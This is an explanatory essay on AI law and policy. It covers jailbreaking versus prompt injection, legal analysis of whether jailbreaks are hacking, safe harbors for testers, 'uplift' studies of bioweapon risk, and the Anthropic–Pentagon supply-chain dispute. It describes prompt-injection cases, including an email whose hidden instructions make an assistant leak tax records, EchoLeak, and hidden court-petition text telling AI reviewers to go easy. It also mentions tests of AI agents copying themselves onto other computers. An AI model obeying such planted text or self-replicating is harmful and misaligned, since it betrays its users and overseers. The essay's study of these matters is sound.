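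President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 brought the term into federal policy. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse, so the definition covered biased answers as well as security vulnerabilities.

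The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical standards, to produce guidelines for these tests. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their red-team results to the government, though the order set no minimum score. The definition therefore helped determine what companies had to disclose until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

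In August 2023, two months before the order, about 2,200 people tested eight AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers called it red teaming, and companies had helped set it up, so the participants had permission. The Axios headline *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) made the same event sound like a break-in.

### From phones to chatbots

"Jailbreaking" became a common computing term after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and owners removed Apple's limits on which programs they could install. In 2010 the US government exempted phone jailbreaking from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing prompts that got around its restrictions and called these jailbreaks too. By 2023 researchers were using the word in their papers.

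People who jailbroke their phones were changing devices they owned, and they thought of themselves as the ones locked in. A chatbot runs on the company's computers, and its users change nothing in the model when they jailbreak it. The metaphor now treats the model as the prisoner, which makes it easy to imagine that it wants to escape.

A model's refusal is a learned tendency, not a barrier like a prison cell. Developers train the model on many examples of requests and preferred responses, including refusals. The training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it is likely to refuse similar requests, though the tendency is weaker for requests unlike those in the examples. In a successful jailbreak the tendency fails, but the model will probably still refuse the next person who asks plainly.

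Companies also put separate filters around the model. One may check the prompt before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. These filters are more like gates, but many also work by estimating how likely a text is to be harmful.

The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, argues that protection based on probability is not enough because attackers will keep trying until they find the 1% of attempts that a filter misses. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of his posts, discusses an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences with attacks that they could adjust after each failure. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had originally reported failure rates near zero. The study tested the defences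 one at a time, whereas companies often combine several.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He named it after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them by mistake. In a post called "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) complained that people were using his term for both.

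He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat the safety measures built into a model. Prompt injection targets an application built on a model, and it is possible because the application combines its developer's trusted instructions with text from other sources. Models receive all of this as one stream and cannot reliably tell instructions from material they are only supposed to process.

It can even happen by accident. Somebody built a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for Willison's software to answer questions. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the documentation included a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be one.

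Willison had two reasons for keeping "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" apart. First, he thought a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, and at worst to help with a crime. Prompt injection could do much more harm when an assistant could read someone's email and send messages, because a stranger's email might tell it to forward private files. Second, a company might buy a product that detects known jailbreaks and wrongly believe it was safe from hidden instructions. A jailbreak filter would not recognise an email asking for the latest sales figures as harmful.

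The first reason has held up less well. Willison wrote in March 2024 that he knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak. By June 2026, a reported jailbreak had prompted an order that took a commercial model offline. Jailbreaks and prompt injections still differ in who gets hurt, since the person typing a jailbreak wants the result, while the victim of a prompt injection is usually the person using the assistant.

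### The argument that it is hacking

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), law professor Ido Kilovaty argues that prompt injection, by which he mostly means what Willison calls jailbreaking, violates the CFAA. He starts from the Supreme Court's test of whether a gate is up or down. He reasons that the code behind an AI system determines what content it will produce, so a user who deliberately gets around that code has passed a closed gate. The user also obtains information, as the CFAA requires, and Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the computer had stored the information or generated it on the spot. Elaborately engineered wording can show that the user acted intentionally.

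Kilovaty also compares these prompts to SQL injection, which Kerr considers illegal. Kilovaty expects an objection from Kerr's distinction between real barriers and "speed bumps", and admits that it is hard to say how good a model's restrictions must be to qualify as a barrier. Kerr's test seems to count against Kilovaty's argument, because it requires a check on who the user is, and a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests usually refuses them from everyone.

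In his longer article, *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) calls the offence exceeding authorized access, the charge for insiders. This fits people with accounts better than access without authorization, the charge he used in 2024. He also suggests ways to separate serious cases from minor ones, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful prompts.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholars Albert and Penney and the machine learning security specialist Siva Kumar, argues that there is a "reasonable case", though not a definitive one, that prompts like these break the law. It distinguishes prompts the attacker types from prompts hidden in something the system will read, and prompts that only extract information from those that also harm the system. It considers each combination under two kinds of offence.

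| Type of case | Obtaining information by unauthorized access | Causing damage |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt that only extracts information | Clear if the person had no right to use the system; unclear for ordinary users | Unlikely, since a leak alone is not damage |
| Typed prompt that harms the system | Also unclear for ordinary users | Plausible, especially if other users are affected |
| Hidden text that only extracts information | Doubtful, because an innocent person gave the system the text | Unlikely |
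| Hidden text that harms the system | Doubtful for the same reason | Possible, but intent is hard to prove |

The Act defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. In one case, a union's mass email campaign met that definition because it clogged a company's phones and email. Courts generally do not count a loss of confidentiality alone as damage.

For ordinary users, the outcome depends on what counts as a separate "area" of a computer. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had files, folders and databases in mind, and a language model has no obvious equivalent. Albert and colleagues find two ideas in the opinion. Some passages describe entering an off-limits area, which a user typing in the permitted box doesn't do. That user is more like a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Under other passages, it is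 enough to obtain information from an area that is off limits to the user, so getting past a safety filter might qualify.

They also suggest a free-speech defence, because a prompt in plain English may have stronger First Amendment protection than computer code, though a court could decide that it works like code. The closest precedent is the Boston transit authority's case against the MIT students who planned to present flaws in its fare system. The authority argued that the talk itself would unlawfully transmit information that could damage a computer. At a 2008 hearing, the judge thought this reading of the Act was probably wrong, but the parties settled before he wrote an opinion.

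### Three examples

Suppose a subscriber rewords a request until a chatbot explains something its maker trained it to refuse. Kilovaty would call this unauthorized access, but would want prosecutors to act only if the content was dangerous. Under Albert and colleagues' analysis, the subscriber may be guilty if "off limits" includes blocked answers, but probably not if the crime requires entering somewhere. A court that followed *hiQ* and looked for something like breaking and entering would probably rule for the subscriber.

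The trespass approach also makes it hard to tell trivial cases from serious ones, because someone who gets a model to tell a rude joke and someone who gets it to write working malware may both have bypassed the same filter. Kilovaty concedes that the nature of the content matters more than the quality of the barrier, and suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorization. If the content matters more, a law against seeking certain dangerous material would address the problem more directly than a law about access.

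Suppose a researcher uses the same prompts to measure how often the chatbot gives harmful answers, although the terms of service forbid such testing. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written before *Van Buren*, warned that breaking the terms might be enough to violate the Act in some parts of the country. That is much less likely now. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reads the decision as protecting people who have some access and use it in ways the owner dislikes.

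The researcher may still have bypassed a filter, and Albert and colleagues point out that good intentions are no defence if that counts as unauthorized access. The Justice Department's 2022 policy directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". It is unclear whether a chatbot's biased or dangerous advice is such a flaw.

In the third example, an accountant asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox. One email contains hidden instructions, which the assistant follows, sending a client's tax records to a stranger. This is prompt injection in Willison's sense, and the comparison with SQL injection fits it best, because the system treats outside text as a command and discloses existing records.

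It is also the example that the CFAA's access offence fits worst. Khanna explains in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the Cornell Policy Review, that the sender never passes through a gate. The assistant had permission to read the inbox, and the accountant did not intend to leak anything. Prosecutors could argue that the sender used the accountant or the assistant as a tool, but Albert and colleagues call a similar theory novel and doubt that a court would accept it. The damage offence probably does not apply either, because the records leaked but nothing was damaged.

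The example is realistic. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a 2026 law firm briefing by Bush and Gray, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single malicious email extract company data without anyone clicking on it. Khanna proposes that "exceeds authorized access" should also cover making an authorized system act outside its user's aims, and that companies deploying such assistants should be liable if they neglect reasonable protections. Until Congress makes changes like these, prosecutors would probably have to rely on fraud laws, which cover lying to get something of value.

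### In court

Lawsuits have not yet settled whether a jailbreak is hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright claims and said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". But OpenAI used the word to discredit the newspaper's evidence against it.

In another case, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Doximity, of using prompts to extract its trade secrets. Doximity replied that the information could not be secret if, as OpenEvidence said, any member of the public could get it by asking. OpenEvidence dropped the trade secret claim and based its case on unauthorized access and unfair business conduct instead. By July 2026 the case was on hold for mediation.

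Bush and Gray think trade secret law is still the stronger approach, because it forbids "improper means" even where nobody has trespassed. In 1970 a federal appeals court applied it to people who had photographed an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane, even though they flew in public airspace. A company that tricks a rival's chatbot into revealing its instructions would struggle to defend itself by saying that the text box was open to everyone. But the law allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it, and no court has decisively ruled on whether questioning a chatbot is more like that or more like deception.

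In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,000 reais, about $16,500, for hiding text in a petition, without relying on a theory of hacking. The text, white on a white background, instructed any AI that read it to contest the petition only superficially. The court's AI tool detected and blocked it. The judge held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted the text, whether or not it worked. That duty binds lawyers in a lawsuit, so the ruling does not help the accountant whose assistant leaked tax records to a stranger.

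### Protection for testers

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith (a "legal safe harbor") or suspend their accounts for the research (a "technical safe harbor"). In return, researchers would have to respect privacy, report serious flaws and follow rules about when to publish. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

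Most leading companies' terms banned jailbreaks and similar tests, and the group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced existing works. The group admitted that its wider account of researchers' fears came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so it could not show how many others had been put off.

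The main objection is that malicious users can also call themselves researchers. The group proposed that universities or other independent bodies should approve researchers in advance, or that companies should set up a fair appeals process for suspended accounts. It also argued that a court could check afterwards whether someone had followed the rules. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, for example over illegal images generated during a test.

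Before the group published its proposal, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, although the group found the new scope ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta offered protection mainly for traditional security research and kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists judged that few companies had kept their July 2023 White House promise to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no AI company had sued to enforce its terms on misuse, and doubted that courts would enforce many of them. Researchers were therefore in more immediate danger of losing their accounts than of being sued.

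Governments did less. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law on digital locks, like the one for phone jailbreaking. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms. The Justice Department has not extended its 2022 policy to all AI research, and CyberScoop reported a warning that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply" to such research.

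HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, tried to fill the gap in January 2026 with a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorized work.

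This promise addresses the central issue in the CFAA dispute. If a company has said in advance that a test is authorized, it hardly matters whether a safety filter is a gate, a speed bump or a tendency. But companies choose whether to make the promise, and it protects only people whose testing they accept.

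## "Uplift" as a measure of danger and a legal threshold

If the content of a jailbroken answer matters more than the filter the user got past, as Kilovaty concedes, someone has to judge how dangerous that content is. Much of what a chatbot can explain about chemistry or computer security is also in libraries and on websites. Since 2023 AI companies and some governments have therefore asked how much a model adds to what people could already do, and many of them call this added ability "uplift".

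Uplift is the gap between success with the model and success with the best other tools, so it changes with the person, the task and the other tools, even when the model stays the same.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose researchers ask biology students to work out why a routine experiment failed. They give four groups of 100 students different tools, with these invented results:

| Tools | Students who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
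|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, no internet | 10 | 45 points |
| Internet | 25 | 30 points |
| Internet and last year's AI models | 52 | 3 points |
| Internet and the new model | 55 | – |

The company could truthfully report either that its model makes students five and a half times as likely to succeed or that it makes almost no difference. The 3-point gap is also too small for this experiment to measure. With 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 11 points to plus 17. The researchers would need more than 4,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points.

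The comparison with last year's models shows what would change if the company withheld the new model while the older ones stayed available, and the comparison with the internet shows how much AI has added altogether. A regulator who looked only at the 3-point gain over last year's models could approve ten such releases in a row, each apparently harmless, and let the success rate rise by 30 points. Relying only on the 30-point gain over the internet, however, might lead a regulator to block a model that gives people little they could not get elsewhere.

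Keeping the comparison group from using AI is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants assigned to work without AI can use a chatbot at home. Either problem would make the model look less helpful than it is.

### The wording in laws and company policies

President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to models that could pose serious risks, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order did not specify what to compare a model with when judging whether it lowered that barrier.

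OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set ability levels at which the company expects to need stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules.

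| Text | Wording on weapons | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Not stated | Reports to the government |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Not stated in the definition | The company assesses the risk and goes ahead only if it is acceptable |
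| California's SB 53 (2025) | "expert-level assistance" | Sources other than AI models | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model | Not stated | Written safety plan and incident reports |
| OpenAI, High level | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools available in 2021 | Strong safeguards before release |
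| Google, "CBRN uplift level 1" | "uplift" for people with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Tighter security and a documented safety argument before release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Filters, access controls and security measures |

Of these texts, only Google's uses "uplift" in the threshold itself. The EU Code uses the word for a testing method, "human uplift studies". Anthropic has used it in the past, and its policy changelog (2026) describes a threshold added in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The word matters less than the baseline for comparison, since "significantly help" would cover much the same models if the baseline stayed the same.

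The laws decide which companies they cover mainly by computing power, not by that comparison. Until officials could write a better test, the 2023 order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. California's law also uses the 10²⁶ figure and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law depends on computing power too, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. The phrases about novices and weapons mostly determine which risks a covered company must examine.

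AI companies use uplift to classify their models, and California's law gives those classifications some legal force. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use and follow their own frameworks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's document for this purpose is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

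California also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. To show that its model added nothing, a company can therefore point to a textbook but not to an older chatbot. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has a similar effect because it predates ChatGPT. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would have to recruit if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

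Google uses two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it may consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. In the students' example, the new model could cross the threshold because of its 30 points, and Google could then count the 3 points in favour of releasing it. This is reasonable for a single release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else.

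None of these texts defines how many points make an improvement "meaningful" or "significant". Google acknowledged in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain", and OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions". The companies often act without settling the question. OpenAI, for instance, treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

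### Trials with novices

In 2024 OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each compared people planning biological tasks with and without a chatbot, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. The studies tested written plans and information-gathering, using models that are now long out of date.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial published by early 2026 of whether AI could help people do the physical work. The 153 participants were people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

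The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but a difference of one person means very little.

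The other results mostly favoured AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

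The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper limit of 2.62 is more useful to policymakers than the lack of a significant difference, because it suggests the average benefit for these people, with these models, was not enormous.

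The trial also shows why the benefit was modest. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Novices may also have been unable to recognise bad answers. Models have improved greatly since, so the trial is poor evidence about what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026. The trial also gave every participant a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

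Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift on tasks done at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and compared those who had several leading AI models with those who had only the internet. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding task each, in one condition.

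Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an increase of 12 percentage points, or roughly 3.4 times the accuracy without AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of the written answers came from only ten people, and the participants knew whether they had AI.

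The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison, but this is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More surprisingly, the AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

AI did not help with one long virology problem, on which the internet group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper on the method, and they think this one document removed the uplift. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

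These two studies used similar models from mid-2025, but one found a 12-point gain in work at the computer and the other found no gain on its main laboratory measure. Which result matters more depends on whether knowledge or hands-on skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ChatGPT o1, uses "real uplift risk" for laboratory work to distinguish it from gains in knowledge. The pilot had too few participants to give statistically significant results.

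Trials like these have influenced at least one release. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, though it had not established this. Earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, so conclusive evidence would have taken a long time to get.

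### What the measure leaves out

Measuring uplift focuses attention on tasks that researchers can set, people they can recruit and one user at a time. Novices are easy to recruit, while specialists in dangerous pathogens are few and expensive.

Yet a small uplift for novices can matter as much as a large one for experts. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack from zero to 1 in 1,000, and an expert team's chance from 20% to 30%. If 1,000 novices and ten expert teams try, the model adds one expected success in each group. No trial of 153 people could detect the change among novices. The experts' attack would probably do more harm. To judge the danger, an official also needs to know how many people will try and how much harm a success would do. Google's threshold accounts for both by referring to "additional expected harm", but estimating that harm requires guesses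 about attackers.

Company policies partly make up for the focus on novices. OpenAI's highest level for biology, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. At that level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns well-funded teams. The published trials provide little evidence about either threshold.

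Uplift studies can also easily miss accidents. Zhang and colleagues warn of harm from well-meaning but careless people. In Hong's trial, people with AI got further through the laboratory work but did not finish it more often. Outside a supervised laboratory, more inexperienced people could end up handling hazardous material without any rise in the measured success rate. The EU Code explicitly covers "attacks or accidents", while the company thresholds for biology mainly concern deliberate weapons-making.

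OpenAI's main thresholds exclude slow harms by design. The company sets a threshold for a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, would be unlikely to meet these criteria even if they eventually did great damage. The criteria are defensible for a policy about catastrophes, but officials who applied them to AI policy as a whole would leave out much of what it covers.

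Uplift also applies only when a model is helping a person. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so it doesn't depend on how often people succeed with other tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had started revising its framework in August, after Astra came close to the threshold.

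### The case for asking about uplift

Someone who claims uplift has to say who would do better, at what, and compared with which tools, so others can test the claim. People can call almost any chemistry textbook "dangerous" without proving anything.

The tests have sometimes contradicted expectations. Hong's trial found that beginners with AI completed the central laboratory tasks no more often than those without it. Forecasters and subject experts had predicted 27% success with AI and 12% without. A leading model had also outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions, which seemed to imply that a beginner with such a model would do well in a laboratory. A debate only about "danger" would not have exposed these mistaken expectations.

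The demand for evidence can also favour inaction, because a weak trial may find no uplift and a company may present that as proof of safety. Trials are slow, too. Hong's ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, by which time the companies had newer models. It is therefore better to state in advance what evidence of uplift would change a decision, and to apply safeguards while the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Uplift has since become one of the factors in a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

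### Uplift as a gain in productivity

Researchers also use "uplift" for any improvements in people's work with AI, including ones that everyone would welcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term mixes questions about safety with questions about performance and implies that AI helps, which a trial may not find.

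In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on average when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since. Because the word "uplift" implies a gain, it would have been odd to report the result as an uplift of minus 19%.

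*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes an uplift study in this second sense, which compares people reproducing published research with and without an AI coding agent. The study has the same baseline problem as the biology trials. Participants in the group without AI had to add a code to every Google search to switch off the AI summaries.

The companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research combine the two senses of "uplift". OpenAI's High level is an impact equal to giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 that "doubling the rate of progress" in its own threshold meant faster improvement in AI, because readers could not tell whether it meant that or more productive researchers. A company could double each researcher's output without doubling the pace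 of AI progress, which also depends on other things, such as computing power.

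## From "AI safety" to "AI security": institutes, suppliers and "distillation attacks"

In 2025 and 2026, officials and companies made national security claims about more and more of AI policy. People are often expected to defer to such claims, whereas claims about uplift can be tested.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, to test advanced models. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects the Institute's focus on serious AI risks with security implications". He gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

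The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Its original remit had ranged from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humans losing control of AI. It would now study criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to this turn towards defence, arguing that the most advanced models have security weaknesses. The renaming did not give the institute the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

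In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name without the word "security". CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the work he assigned the centre was largely security work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

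Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in focus from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

The institutes' published work gives each of them some support. In late 2024, before either name changed, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, mainly for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development, so weapons and cyberattacks were already central to their work.

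The British institute dropped bias as a subject but kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 it published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers, and that summer it started a fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Kyle had signalled that this work would continue in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), in which he warned of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

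The American centre's work changed more visibly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, including how often they repeated the Chinese government's claims. The evaluation followed from Lutnick's instructions, which he could also have given to a body with "safety" in its title.

Politics probably explains both names better than the institute's work does. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kyle's department called the change a "reset" and linked it to the government's plans for economic growth (DSIT, 2025). A British minister who wanted American cooperation and investment had good reason to drop the word "safety", which the US administration disliked.

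### A law against saboteurs

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the security label "supply chain risk" had immediate legal consequences. Congress created the category in 2010 because the military bought computer equipment from all over the world, and a hostile government might tamper with it before delivery. The law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems without the usual hearing. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gave agencies across the government a similar power.

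American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

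On February 24, 2026, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence. He was threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. Formal papers citing both laws followed in early March. The Pentagon could have ended its own purchases by choosing another supplier, but the label also kept other contractors from using Claude in covered military work. Hegseth went further and forbade military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that the government's lawyers later conceded had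 no basis in the statute.

### Two courts, two definitions

Anthropic had to challenge the two uses of the label in different courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company under the 2010 law. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she reasoned that Congress had aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

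The evidence of a threat was also thin. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could attempt that, and that Anthropic stood out only because it had questioned the Pentagon and explained its refusal in public. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation: "I think we are very close here."

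On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the 2018 law. The definitions differ in a few words.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Broadest description of the effect | "otherwise degrade" its working | "otherwise manipulate" its working |
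| Was Anthropic covered? | No | Yes, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), written by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. The evidence included restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped some tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had weighed similar evidence differently. The refusals she examined came from a commercial version used by a health agency, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about the military operation, but the company had not tried to stop it.

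The majority used a dictionary sense of "manipulate", roughly to operate or control with skill, which does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's view that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the same list of verbs as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

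Suppose one company sells the army drones with a hidden switch that lets a foreign government ground them. Another sells drones that will not fly over cities, and states this limit in the contract. The first company is a supply chain risk under either law. On the majority's reading, the second could be a risk too if the Pentagon considered the limit unreasonable, because its software would "deny" the army a function. Henderson objected that a contractor able and willing to enforce such a limit would automatically qualify as a supply chain risk.

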